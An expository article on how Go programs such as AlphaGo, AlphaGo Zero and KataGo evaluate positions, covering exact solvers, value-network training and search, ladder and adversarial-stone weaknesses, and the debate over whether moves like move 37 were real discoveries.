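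For boards with at least two rows, the work of solving Go grows about tenfold for every two or three points added. Kharma and Schintke estimate that 6×6 would take at least 10^14 search steps, or about 50 days on one of their machines. If that growth continued up to 361 points, a 19×19 proof would take more than 10^100 times as much work as 6×6. The only proven result for the full board is that White cannot force a win without komi, because if White had a winning strategy as the second player, Black could pass on the first move and use it.

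### One board, two exact values

On the 4×7 board, Black wins by 28 points under the rules that MIGOS used and by 12 under positional superko. Kharma and Schintke traced the difference by replaying the perfect game that van der Werf and Winands had published. Every move in that game is legal under superko, and Black still captures everything, but superko lets White do much better after Black's 25th move.

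The published reply is A2, but White should play G2, after which perfect play gives Black only 3 points. If Black attacks in the obvious way, White eventually captures a stone at B1 in a ko. Black cannot retake immediately because that would recreate an earlier board. Normally Black would play elsewhere first, but on this small board every move that changes the position puts Black's own large group in atari. Black has to pass, White also passes, and the game ends with White's group still on the board, which players call moonshine life. To avoid this, Black has to accept a seki and win 15–12.

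Under the MIGOS rules, the same ko fails for White. Black's pass lifts the ban on recapturing, and two passes right after a ko capture don't end the game, so Black retakes the ko and then captures White's large group. Under superko, Black's best play is to leave the published line earlier, which wins by 12.

Both searches are correct. The two rule sets differ in what a pass does to a ko and in how many passes end the game, and on 4×7 these details change the value by 16 points. An exact value is therefore exact only for a particular set of rules. Such differences seem uncommon, since the only other board where the two rule sets give different values is 2×2. Nobody knows whether these rule differences affect the value of the empty 19×19 board.

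### A learned model that cannot change the answer

Sanko relies on a learned estimate too, but only to decide where to search first. A small statistical model looks at 14 features, such as the number of stones, liberties and groups in atari, and estimates the probability p that the player to move wins. Kharma and Schintke trained it on positions that the solver had already decided. A new position starts with these estimates of the remaining work:

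$$\text{to prove a win: } 1 - 64 \ln p \qquad\qquad \text{to disprove it: } 1 - 64 \ln (1-p)$$

If the model gives the player a 90% chance of winning, the numbers are about 8 for proving the win and 148 for disproving it, so a proof should take much less search than a disproof. On 64 test positions, the model reduced the search by a factor of 4.7 compared with giving every new position the same numbers.

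The solver treats a position as decided only when it has a proof. The model's starting numbers are never zero or infinite, so even an extreme estimate cannot count as a proof. If the model is wrong, the solver spends time on bad lines and may fail to finish, but any result it reports is the same as with a perfect model. KataGo's search has no such safeguard because it has to choose a move long before it can prove anything, so a wrong estimate can lead directly to a losing move.

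A solver may also benefit from estimating how much work a proof will take. The easiest win to prove is often not the one that looks most promising, so Randall and colleagues combine the chance of winning with the expected amount of work. Suppose a player has three candidate moves, and the opponent is thought to win 80% of the time after the first and 75% after the second. The solver needs to examine the third move only if the first two fail, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, so it counts 60% of the work for that move. Other researchers train a network to predict the size of the proof instead of the winner. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) describes the use of such a network for 7×7 Killall-Go, a variant that White wins by making a single group live.

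### Life-and-death problems on the full board

Programs can sometimes find exact answers to small enough questions on a 19×19 board, such as whether a particular group can survive. The answer to such a life-and-death problem usually depends on only a small part of the board, which older solvers needed a person to mark in advance. Marking too large an area slowed the search, and marking too small an area could lead to a wrong answer.

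Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, examined solvers that find the area themselves. When such a solver shows that a group lives after a certain enemy move, it records the points on which this depends, called the relevance zone. The defender can answer any enemy move outside the zone in the same way, so the solver can skip those moves. A neural network guides the search. It learned from self-play on 2,946 problems to prefer moves that make a group live quickly.

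The researchers tested the new approach on 106 problems from a well-known collection by the professional Cho Chikun. An earlier method had solved 11 of them. The new approach solved 68 within five minutes each, and 83 after the researchers added a table of local patterns. Each pattern can be reused on any board with the same stones inside the zone, whatever is outside it.

In two of the seven problems the researchers studied closely, a solver found a different answer from the book. In one, the book gives a single correct first move, but the solver proved that another also works. In the other, the book rejects the solver's move because it leaves the group with less territory. The solver searched only for a way to keep the group alive, so its proof is correct but doesn't show that a player should choose the move. The researchers suggest adding a minimum amount of territory to the search goal.

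The network also misjudged some rare patterns, which slowed the solvers but did not make their proofs wrong. In one such pattern, ishinoshita, a player lets the opponent capture some stones and then plays in the emptied space to capture stones in return. In one ishinoshita problem, the network rated a position at 0.99 for White, on a scale from −1 to 1, although Black wins with correct play. The solver without the pattern table needed 522,342 search steps to prove Black's win, compared with 46,557 for the solver with it. The researchers think these patterns were too rare in the training games.

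### Testing KataGo against exact endgame values

Researchers can also use exact solvers to measure a program's mistakes without relying on a stronger program. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tests KataGo on endgame puzzles in which secure stones separate the last contested areas. An exact solver can analyse each area separately and combine the results, even when the solution is more than 60 moves long. White moves first in each puzzle and wins by half a point with perfect play.

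On the 22 original puzzles, a strong KataGo network chose a correct move 58% of the time without search and 74% with 100 visits. It did much better on easier positions. When KataGo played against the exact solver with 500 visits per move, it kept its win in 90.8% of games from one set of positions and in all games from another.

More search didn't always help. One puzzle has a single winning move, and KataGo missed it even with a very deep search. After 25,600 visits, it devoted almost all further visits to a losing move. In another puzzle, it found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one when it searched longer. It rated the winning and losing moves about equally high throughout.

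The puzzles come from a book by Berlekamp and Wolfe, who chose positions where a half-point mistake decides the game. These failures are therefore weak evidence about KataGo's strength in ordinary play, but they show that its estimates can remain on the wrong side of a known game value after tens of thousands of visits.

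## What a value network estimates, and how search uses it

A value network learns to predict who wins when the program plays against itself, because nobody knows the result of perfect play from ordinary 19×19 positions. The search then averages these predictions. Both the predictions and the averaging can introduce errors, so a lost position may have a high estimate even after a long search.

### The training target

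Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how AlphaGo Zero learned. Its network takes as input a position s, made up of the current board, the seven boards before it and the colour to play. It outputs a probability for each move and a value v between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and 1 (a certain win). Training on positions from self-play games adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

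$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

- z is the result of the game, 1 if the player to move in position s went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
- π_a is the probability that the search gave to move a, based on how many visits the move received, and p_a is the network's own probability for it.
- θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. The constant c is 0.0001, a small penalty that discourages the network from fitting individual games too closely.

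The term (z − v)² trains the value network. Suppose that the player to move won a fraction q of the games from a certain kind of position. The average squared error is then

$$q(1 - v)^2 + (1 - q)(1 + v)^2$$

which is smallest at v = 2q − 1. If the player won 70% of the games, the best output is 0.4, which corresponds to a win estimate of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. All estimates below use that scale.

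A perfectly trained value network would therefore give the chance of winning when recent versions of the program play both sides. This chance can differ greatly from the game value. Suppose Black could capture a large White group by a sequence that the program never finds when playing either side. White then wins nearly all the self-play games from that position, so a perfectly trained network would give White a 0.99 chance of winning, although White would lose against perfect play.

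Training also ignores errors in positions that never occur. If d(s) is the share of training positions that are s, and v̄(s) is the average result from s in self-play, the average value loss is

$$\sum_s d(s)\left[\big(v(s) - \bar v(s)\big)^2 + 1 - \bar v(s)^2\right]$$

The term 1 − v̄(s)² reflects uncertainty in the games' outcomes, which no network can remove. Where d(s) is zero, a wrong value adds nothing to the loss. The network still outputs a value there, extrapolated from other positions, and it may be accurate or far off.

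AlphaGo Zero's predictions of human games fit this account. A network trained for three days predicted the results of professional games with an error of 0.177, compared with 0.25 for always guessing 50%. A larger network, trained for 40 days, had an error of 0.180. It was a much stronger player but predicted human games no better, perhaps because human mistakes make the results hard to predict.

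### What KataGo predicts besides the winner

A whole game gives the value network only one win-or-loss label. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, therefore had KataGo also predict who will own each point at the end and by how much the winner will win. KataGo's loss has these additional terms for ownership and score:

$$-\frac{1.5}{b^2}\sum_{l}\sum_{p} o(l,p)\log \hat o(l,p)$$

$$-\,0.02\sum_x p_s(x)\log \hat p_s(x) \;+\; 0.02\sum_x\Big(\sum_{y<x} \big(p_s(y) - \hat p_s(y)\big)\Big)^2$$

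Here b is the width of the board, and o(l, p) is 1 if player p owns point l at the end of the game, 0 if the opponent does, and 0.5 if they share it. p_s(x) is 1 if x is the actual final margin and 0 otherwise. Symbols with hats are the network's predictions. The logarithmic score term rewards predicting the exact margin, while the squared term rewards predictions close to it.

Wu added these targets because the result of a lost game doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged. If the program lost because a corner group died unexpectedly, the network's ownership predictions will be far from the labels in that corner and roughly right elsewhere, so training corrects the estimate where the mistake was. In training runs of about two days, KataGo without these targets took 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

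The labels come from the scored final board, so they provide much more exact information per game. But they still describe how self-play games end, so a group that the program never captures in self-play gets the label "alive" on all its points.

KataGo's search also uses the score prediction. It adds a limited bonus to the win estimate for a larger expected margin, which makes the program more useful for handicap games and for reviewing human games. The examples below leave this bonus out.

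### The formula that directs the search

At every position that a visit passes through, the search takes the move a with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

This rule is a version of PUCT. Q(s, a) is the average of the estimates from earlier visits through move a, from the point of view of the player to move. P(s, a) is the policy network's probability for the move, called its prior, and N(s, a) is the move's visit count. The constant c_puct, which Wu set to 1.1, controls how much the search explores.

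The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that look plausible but have had few visits. If a position has had 100 visits, an untried move with a prior of 0.5 gets a bonus of 5.5. If the move has had 49 of those visits, its bonus is only 0.11, the same as for an untried move with a prior of 0.01. The search therefore starts with the moves that the policy network rates highly, and relies more on the averages as visits accumulate.

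A low prior can keep a good move out of the search for a long time. KataGo values an untried move at up to 0.2 below the average for the position. With Wu's published settings, and if the other moves keep their averages, a move with a prior of 1% gets its first visit after roughly 330 visits to the position. At a prior of 0.1% this takes about 33,000 visits, and at 0.01% about 3.3 million.

Search makes the program much stronger than the network alone. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it picked moves directly, compared with 5,185 for the full program with five seconds per move. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about five games in a million against the full program.

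### Where the exact rules enter

The rules of Go supply exact results for the training label z and for any finished game that a visit reaches inside the search tree. Silver and colleagues used Tromp-Taylor scoring for both, because human scoring is not well defined if a game stops before the boundaries are settled. Everywhere else, the search averages the network's estimates. In the opening and middle game, visits almost never reach the end of a game, so nearly every value in the tree is an estimate.

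Even the training labels were not always exact. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned most games that looked lost, so those results depended on the program's own estimate. The researchers turned off resignation in 10% of the games to measure how often the program would have resigned a game it could have won, and they kept that rate below 5%.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) report in *ELF OpenGo* that their network overestimated White's chances early in training, so the program resigned too soon as Black and the training games became less varied. They dealt with this error, which can reinforce itself, by training on equal numbers of games won by Black and by White.

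KataGo plays its training games to the end, which avoids this problem. But once the search has given one side less than a 5% chance of winning for five turns in a row, KataGo plays the rest of the game with less search and records fewer positions from it, down to a tenth of the usual number. This saves computation when the estimate is right, but makes training less likely to correct the estimate when it is wrong.

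Exact results presumably spread backwards from the end of the game. With an untrained network, a search gives useful information only near the end, where it can reach finished boards. Training on those results improves the estimates for slightly earlier positions, and so on back to the opening. Tian and colleagues tested whether ELF OpenGo learned endgame moves first and found only weak evidence that it did. Opening moves lagged behind, which they attributed to a temporary training problem, but middle-game and endgame moves improved at almost the same rate.

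### How a losing move keeps the best average

Because the search averages estimates, it can prefer a losing move to a safe one. Consider a made-up position in which the program has two candidate moves. The first allows the opponent to capture a large group and win, but the capture takes several moves, and the network doesn't recognise the danger until the stones are nearly gone. The search has given this move 1,000 visits. Of these, 950 ended in positions that the network values at 0.99, and 50 reached the capture, worth 0. The average is

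$$\frac{950 \times 0.99 + 50 \times 0}{1000} = 0.9405$$

The other move is safe but averages only 0.93, so the search prefers the losing move. The search has found the refutation in fifty of its visits to the losing move, and a human who saw that line once would reject the move. The move's value under perfect play is 0, since the opponent will choose the capture, but the capture has a weight of only 5% in the average.

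This situation usually doesn't last. PUCT also chooses the opponent's moves, based on their average value for the opponent. Once a few visits have reached the capture, the opponent's moves leading to it have higher averages, so PUCT visits them more often. If every further visit to the losing move reached the capture, 12 more would bring its average below 0.93.

The program might still play the losing move if it ran out of time at that point, because it normally plays the move with the most visits. If the safe move had received 300 visits, it would need over 700 more to catch up. For KataGo's matches against other programs, Wu used a different rule that compares cautious estimates of the moves' values, which makes this mistake less likely.

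### When more visits help

More visits correct a wrong estimate if they reach positions that the network evaluates correctly. Sometimes these positions are only a few moves away. In one life-and-death problem that Shih and colleagues studied, the network's values were inaccurate for the first two moves of the solution but pointed to the right result from the third move on. A small search is enough to correct an error like that. It was also enough against the passing attack, where the game was two moves from ending.

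The number of visits the search needs to find a refutation rises quickly with the refutation's length. Wu notes that visits are roughly proportional to the priors when all moves have the same average value. Suppose that the opponent needs a series of precise moves, each with a prior of 0.2, that the program's replies are forced, and that the network rates the opponent's options equally until the capture is complete. About 8 visits in 1,000 will follow the whole line if the opponent needs three such moves, but only about one in 15,600 will if the opponent needs six.

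The program's own replies cause further delay. When the search refutes one defence, it moves to the next defence that the network rates highly. Each defence can add many estimates of 0.99 to the average before the search refutes it.

Averaging removes errors that differ from one position to the next, but not errors that the positions share. In a simplified model, each estimate has a shared error β and an independent error of typical size σ. The average of N estimates is then typically off by

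$$\sqrt{\beta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}}$$

If the estimates' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 1,000 estimates is typically off by about 0.006. If every estimate is also 0.3 too high, the average will be about 0.3 too high, however long the program searches among such positions.

With unlimited visits, the search would eventually try every line and find the game value. In practice, it corrects a shared error only when enough visits go past the positions the network evaluates incorrectly and reach either a finished game or a position it evaluates correctly.

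### Why self-play leaves some errors in place

Self-play should remove many errors, because a program that misjudges a position will often lose from it, and the result will correct the estimate. Wang and colleagues expect that self-play has already found the exploits easiest to discover. They also note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training has no such guarantee, because it never computes the best possible reply to the current program.

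An error disappears only if the games reach the misjudged position and the player who stands better than the network estimates finds the right continuation, often enough to affect training.

Suppose the network rates some kind of position at 0.99 for White although Black could win with a long capture. The program uses the same network for both sides, so Black's estimate is 0.01. Black is the only player who could expose the error, but it will avoid such positions when it can. If White can force one, Black still has to find the capture, and the search gives those moves few visits because they look no better than any others. White then wins most of these games, and the labels confirm the wrong estimate.

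Programs add randomness during training to avoid getting stuck like this. For the first 30 moves of each self-play game, AlphaGo Zero picked moves in proportion to their visits instead of always taking the most visited one. It also mixed 25% random noise into the priors at the start of every search, so that the search might try any move. But Wu observed that even a good move suggested by the noise could get a poor first estimate and then no more visits. KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of visits on each move it has tried, about four out of 600 for a move with a prior of 1%. This helps when a few visits are enough to show that the move is good.

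Random moves are also unlikely to form a plan. If each move of a strange-looking plan has a 1% chance of being played, a three-move plan will occur about once in a million opportunities, and a ten-move plan about once in 10^20.

Wu also added variety deliberately. In 5% of games, KataGo considers 3 to 10 random moves early on and plays the best of them, which leads to unusual openings. In 2.5% of positions, it tries an alternative move and records how the search would respond. KataGo doesn't play these side branches out to a result, so it uses the search's win estimate as the label. If the search misjudges the position, the network learns the same misjudgment. Wu included this variety mainly to make KataGo better at analysing amateur games, and thought most of it had little effect on playing strength.

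### Ladders

One well-known weakness involves the ladder, a tactic that beginners learn in their first weeks. Black puts a White stone in atari, White extends and has two liberties, and Black takes one of them so that White is in atari again. This repeats in a diagonal zigzag across the board until White reaches the edge and loses all the chased stones. But if another White stone is in the path, White connects to it and escapes, and Black is left with a long row of weak stones. The result can depend on one stone on the far side of the board, dozens of moves away.

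People read a ladder by following the diagonal with their eyes, but ladders are surprisingly hard for self-play programs to learn. AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in training than many more advanced ideas, and ELF OpenGo never fully mastered them.

Tian and colleagues tested ELF OpenGo on decisive ladder positions from 100 games played on a server for Go programs. Its error rate rose whenever the researchers reduced the size of the training steps, then recovered, but the program was still making mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits per move reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them. The researchers suspect the cause is the network's convolutional design, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. They think the network memorised particular ladders instead of learning a general way to read them.

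Despite these mistakes, ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against top professionals. In some of those games its win estimate suddenly dropped, which the researchers take as a sign of weaknesses such as misread ladders. The professionals gained an advantage but couldn't keep it. A program can therefore make a basic and persistent error and still win every game against strong humans, as long as it is good enough at everything else.

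In KataGo, conventional code works out which stones a player can capture in a ladder and gives this to the network as part of its input. KataGo's better handling of ladders therefore doesn't show that self-play would eventually have solved the problem. Wu measured the benefit only together with other handwritten additions, such as information about liberties and pass-alive areas. Without any of these, training took 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength.

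### Lee Sedol's move 78

The most famous misjudgment by a Go program came in the fourth game between Lee and AlphaGo, on 13 March 2016. AlphaGo, playing Black, had built a large framework in the centre. Lee played move 78 inside it, on the 11-11 point. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said AlphaGo had given the move a vanishingly small probability.

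According to Hassabis, AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79, when its value network put its chance of winning at about 70%, and the estimate "dived on move 87" (WGBH, *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer*, 2016). He did not say how far it fell. AlphaGo then played several strange moves that lost points and eventually resigned.

AlphaGo had searched the move so little beforehand because PUCT gives few visits to a reply with a tiny prior. The low prior does not explain the mistake at move 79, because by then the stone was on the board and AlphaGo could use its whole search on the new position. Its estimates of what would follow must have been wrong too, and the value network rated the position as bad for AlphaGo only after eight more moves.

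The 2016 version of AlphaGo combined the value network's estimates with the results of rollouts, which are fast simulated games played from positions in the search tree. A rollout ends with a real score, but the moves leading to it are weak, so the result is still only a rough estimate of who is ahead. AlphaGo Zero later dropped rollouts.

Lee's move probably did not win by force. DeepMind's Aja Huang said in June 2016 that the team had fixed the weakness, and that AlphaGo would now answer move 78 correctly and keep Black's advantage. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review of the game by the online analysis service AI Sensei, also found that KataGo would keep a comfortable lead. If both assessments are right, 70% was a reasonable estimate before AlphaGo's reply and much too high after it. However, both also rely on value networks and search, and nobody has proved the game value of the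 position.

### Two stones that should not matter

Lee found one such position during a game. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) searched for such positions systematically in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* They took positions from existing games and added one or two stones that made no real difference, usually one of each colour, to see whether a program's evaluation would change.

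The researchers used a strong KataGo network with 800 visits as an examiner. They counted a stone as meaningless if it lay in one player's territory and changed the examiner's win estimate by at most 10 percentage points compared with passing. The program under test had to evaluate the original position correctly. The researchers counted a success when the added stones either made the program's win estimate wrong by at least 50 percentage points or led it to play a move that lowered the examiner's win estimate by at least 50 percentage points.

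In one position from an AlphaGo Zero self-play game, KataGo plays Black and correctly chooses E1, which kills a White group. After the researchers add two irrelevant stones at B19 and P1, KataGo with 50 visits plays E11 instead. This saves four Black stones but gives up the much larger gain from E1, which even amateurs can see is the better move.

The researchers repeated the search on 19 AlphaGo Zero games with different numbers of visits for KataGo. With up to two added stones, they found at least one failure in the following shares of the games:

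| KataGo's visits per move | Win estimate badly wrong | Losing move chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

These percentages show that such mistakes are easy to find for someone who looks for them, and that search starts to remove them at around 50 visits. They don't measure how often KataGo makes the mistakes, because a game counted if KataGo failed on even one of its altered positions, and each game had about 600,000 of those on average.

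The examiner is also a learned program, so the researchers asked three amateur players to check 100 examples. The players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of the examples, and agreed about the rest after more thought. When shown the correct move for comparison, they recognised every bad move chosen by a network without search, but only 70% of those chosen with search, which were subtler.

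A stronger program did not always have more reliable estimates. KataGo wins more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero when both use 800 visits. In tests without search, using a stricter threshold of 70 points, Lan and colleagues could mislead KataGo's win estimate in 94% of games, compared with 84% for Leela Zero. They could mislead KataGo's choice of moves less often than Leela Zero's, in 82% of games compared with 93%.

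Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. The network's input includes the recent moves, and the added stones appear as the latest moves. KataGo therefore receives a history in which it has just wasted a move, which it would be unlikely to do in a real game. They also point out that an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could win more easily, for example by making it resign.

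Lan and colleagues' own results partly support the first objection. They found that the networks rely too much on the last move. In the example above, even the network without search chooses E1 if the last move in its input is a nearby White move at E3. The misleading history explains only some of the failures, however. When they averaged the network's move probabilities over two orders of the recent moves, the share of games in which they could induce a losing move fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with two.

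The second objection means that the method cannot be used to beat KataGo in a game. It matters less for the accuracy of the value network, because the network should be able to assess any legal position. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer a program into the positions they found, and they suggest training an opponent to do so. They did not accept the passing attack as a solution, because KataGo wins those games under ordinary human scoring.

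## New moves found in self-play and the evidence for them

Value networks misjudge some positions, but they have also led programs to moves that human players once rejected and now imitate. Players and developers often call these moves discoveries. Google DeepMind (2017), for example, announced that AlphaGo Zero had "discovered new knowledge" while playing against itself. The usual argument for calling them discoveries is that the programs playing them win, but the rules score only the whole game, so a win does not by itself show that a particular move was good.

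### Move 37

AlphaGo played its most famous move on 10 March 2016, in the second game against Lee Sedol. Lee, playing White, had just placed a stone at Q11, on the fourth line from the right edge, to claim territory on that side. AlphaGo answered at P10. The diagram leaves out all other stones, and column T is the edge of the board:

```
      N O P Q R S T
  12  . . . . . . .
  11  . . b O . . .
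  10  . . X a . . .
   9  . . . . . . .
```

In a shoulder hit, Black plays diagonally next to a White stone, on the side facing the centre, and presses it towards the edge. White normally gains territory along the edge, while Black gains strength in the centre. A shoulder hit usually targets a stone on the third line. Against a stone on the fourth line, it gives White a wider strip of territory, which professionals thought was too much to concede.

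Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, thought the move was a transmission error. According to Ken Regan's *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), Redmond considered P7 more normal because it would support Black's stones in the lower right. Regan at first thought it looked like a beginner's move, because White could reply by securing the whole right side. Lee spent more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes on the reply and chose instead to protect the area above. By the end of the game, AlphaGo had pushed White's border on the right two lines closer to the edge than where Regan thought White could have held it.

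AlphaGo's earlier play also made sense after the shoulder hit. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, pointed out that move 15, a threat to cut, usually comes much later and never before an extension along the bottom. After AlphaGo added moves 29 and 37, the three stones worked together, and Black ended up with 10 points of territory in that area.

Google said after the match that a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. The figure comes from a network trained on human games, which AlphaGo used to decide where to start searching. It is about thirty times lower than the chance of picking the move's location, P10, at random from the empty points. It measures how unusual the move was, so a terrible move could receive the same probability. Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game.

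The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that a move with such a low prior must have scored very well once the search tried it. The search also involved some random sampling, so the same program might not have chosen the move on a second attempt.

### Was it decisive?

Lee resigned after 211 moves, and accounts of the loss differ. In Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk blamed Lee's mistakes in overtime. A post in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* says that another professional, Myungwan Kim, had found almost nothing to criticise in Lee's play by about move 150. Lee was ahead for several stretches after move 37, according to an expert commentary that Regan consulted. But Lee told reporters that he had never felt he was leading, according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against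 Lee Sedol* (2016).

Ten years later, Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that the move "proved to be decisive" because the stone turned out to be perfectly placed for AlphaGo's win about a hundred moves later. KataGo's analysis doesn't support this. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used KataGo to evaluate every position of the game with 500 visits. The biggest jump in AlphaGo's winning chances came at move 50. Lee played the even-numbered moves, so the jump probably reflects a mistake by him.

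Wu gave a similar account in the LessWrong discussion *What was so great about move 37*. KataGo's evaluation hardly changes around move 37, Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves that were about equally good. Before search, a recent KataGo network gives the shoulder hit a probability of about 25%, whereas AlphaGo's network gave a 0.01% probability that a human would play it. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) found that KataGo would play one other exchange first and then the same move.

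If KataGo's evaluation is right, the professionals who dismissed move 37 were wrong, but the move was one of several good ones and so a smaller discovery than its reputation suggests. Even so, Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that the move convinced him AlphaGo was creative.

### Openings that AlphaGo Zero adopted and dropped

AlphaGo Zero shows more clearly how a program's preferences develop, because it started from random play and Silver and colleagues recorded its openings as it learned. They focused on joseki, established corner sequences that players consider fair to both sides.

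During its three-day training run, AlphaGo Zero found five common human joseki without seeing any human games. Silver and colleagues also report that the corner sequence it played most often changed during training. After 10 hours, it most often played a corner move that they describe as weak. After 47 hours, the most frequent sequence was a 3-3 invasion in a form that human professionals also play. AlphaGo Zero later replaced this with a new variation.

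After 3 hours of self-play training, AlphaGo Zero chased captures like a human beginner. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of life and death, influence and territory. In a game from the 70th hour, the players fought several battles and a complicated ko, and White won by half a point.

After only 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version that beat Lee. It was therefore already superhuman when it preferred the 47-hour sequence, yet further training replaced that sequence. The older sequence isn't necessarily bad, because a small change in the network can decide which of two almost equally good sequences it plays most often.

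Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours of training. The comparison doesn't show which of AlphaGo Zero's differences from human play helped.

Some of these differences also exist between programs. 361points' *AlphaGo Zero Patterns* notes that AlphaGo Zero ignores an opponent's approach to its corner stone more often than AlphaGo Master did, which lets the opponent approach from the other side as well. Human players traditionally answered the second approach by wedging a stone in, but AlphaGo Zero never does so in its published games. It may have tried the wedge early in training and dropped it, or it may hardly have explored it.

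### The early 3-3 invasion

The 3-3 point lies on the third line from both edges of a corner. When White has a stone on the neighbouring 4-4 point, Black can play at 3-3 and take the corner. In return, White builds a wall facing the rest of the board.

Go teaching long held that invading the corner early in the game was a mistake. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, explain that the textbook sequence secures the corner but gives the opponent too much influence, the effect that strong stones have on the area around them. AlphaGo invaded early but left out four moves of the sequence. This makes the corner slightly less secure for Black, the invader, but Black can still escape along the side or complete the sequence later, and White gets only moderate influence.

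The traditional advice may therefore have been right about the textbook sequence. AlphaGo's discovery was a different continuation, which made the early invasion worth playing. Professionals had long used the invasion itself later in the game.

By April 2017, at least one professional had tried AlphaGo's version in an official game. It has since spread to ordinary clubs and servers. An amateur in the LessWrong discussion says the invasion is common in games at their level and other variations have practically disappeared. According to them, average players can't follow all the reasons and avoid the old moves because "we have been told they are now bad".

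Baker and Fan describe a similar change in the Magic Sword, a notoriously complicated family of joseki. AlphaGo had originally learned from human games and usually followed known joseki, but here it often took territory and let its opponent shut it in. Most players would have refused this trade because it gives the opponent a powerful wall. AlphaGo's later moves showed that the wall could become a target if the opponent didn't reinforce it. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top professionals, then played AlphaGo's line in a tournament game and won.

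### What a won game shows about one move

The argument for calling such moves discoveries is that the rules score finished games exactly and the program wins nearly all its games against strong opponents, so its unfamiliar moves are good.

Exact scoring plays a smaller part in some famous games than the argument implies. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* lists all five games of that match as ending by resignation, so no one counted a final board after move 37. Lee was very probably right to resign, but he did so based on his own assessment of the position.

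The premise about winning has better support. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that beat Lee, and 89 of 100 against AlphaGo Master with two hours of thinking time per side. Winning also depends on the opponent's strength, but these were the strongest opponents DeepMind had.

The conclusion does not follow, however, because the score reflects the whole game. With a komi that prevents ties, every position is a win for one side under perfect play. A losing mistake is a move that turns a won position into a lost one. Only the player who is winning can make one, so losing mistakes alternate between the players. If Black wins the game, either White made the last losing mistake, or nobody made one and Black was winning from the start. The result does not show whether Black made a losing mistake earlier. Black could have made one at move 37 and still won if White made the last one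 at move 50.

Baker and Fan describe a game in which AlphaGo played six stones along the second line, gaining only about 4 points of territory while making White stronger on the outside. According to a Go saying, playing on the second line brings only defeat. But AlphaGo gradually wore down White's influence and reached a winning position. Baker and Fan think the six stones were worth it because they kept White's groups apart. This is plausible, but AlphaGo could also have reached a winning position if the six stones were a mistake and White made a mistake later.

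Detecting a small improvement from a new move takes many games. Suppose a new opening move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%. With 1,000 games for each move, the measured difference has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the improvement would be too small to distinguish from chance. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes about 20,000 games with each move.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first training run, and its value network pools the results of similar positions. This lets a program learn to prefer one opening move to another even though its search stops far short of the end of the game. But the program tries a move more often when it already looks good, so self-play isn't a controlled experiment.

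The pooled results also depend on how the program plays afterwards. An opening that leads to difficult fighting may be best for a program that handles the fighting well, while a human may do better with a simpler one. The program might also reject a good opening because it never finds the right follow-up.

### Evidence beyond the score

For most openings, the best additional evidence is that separately trained programs choose the same moves. AlphaGo Master started from human games and used some handwritten knowledge of Go, while AlphaGo Zero started from random play, yet both preferred the 3-3 invasion at some stage. KataGo, a program from different developers, also rates move 37 highly. These programs are unlikely to share a preference that arose by accident in one training run.

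Agreement between programs is weaker evidence against errors that come from the training method. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used the same basic algorithm, and KataGo uses a similar one. If self-play rarely reaches the positions that show why a move is bad, several of these programs may overrate it.

Whether this is a serious worry depends on the kind of position. Wu considers Go programs far better than humans at judging quiet positions with many reasonable moves, and weakest in sharp fights that require exact calculation. Top professionals still occasionally calculate such fights better than the programs. The value of move 37 depended mainly on whether Black would benefit from the resulting stones over the next 50 to 100 moves, and programs are strongest at that kind of judgment. An opening that immediately starts a complicated fight deserves more suspicion.

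Matches between versions of a program measure overall strength, but they don't isolate the effect of a new opening. During AlphaGo Zero's training, a new network replaced the current best one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time. But a new network could also pass with a worse opening if its middle game had improved enough. To test one opening, the same program could play both sides in thousands of games, starting from the positions before and after the new moves, though the results would show only how good the opening is for that program.

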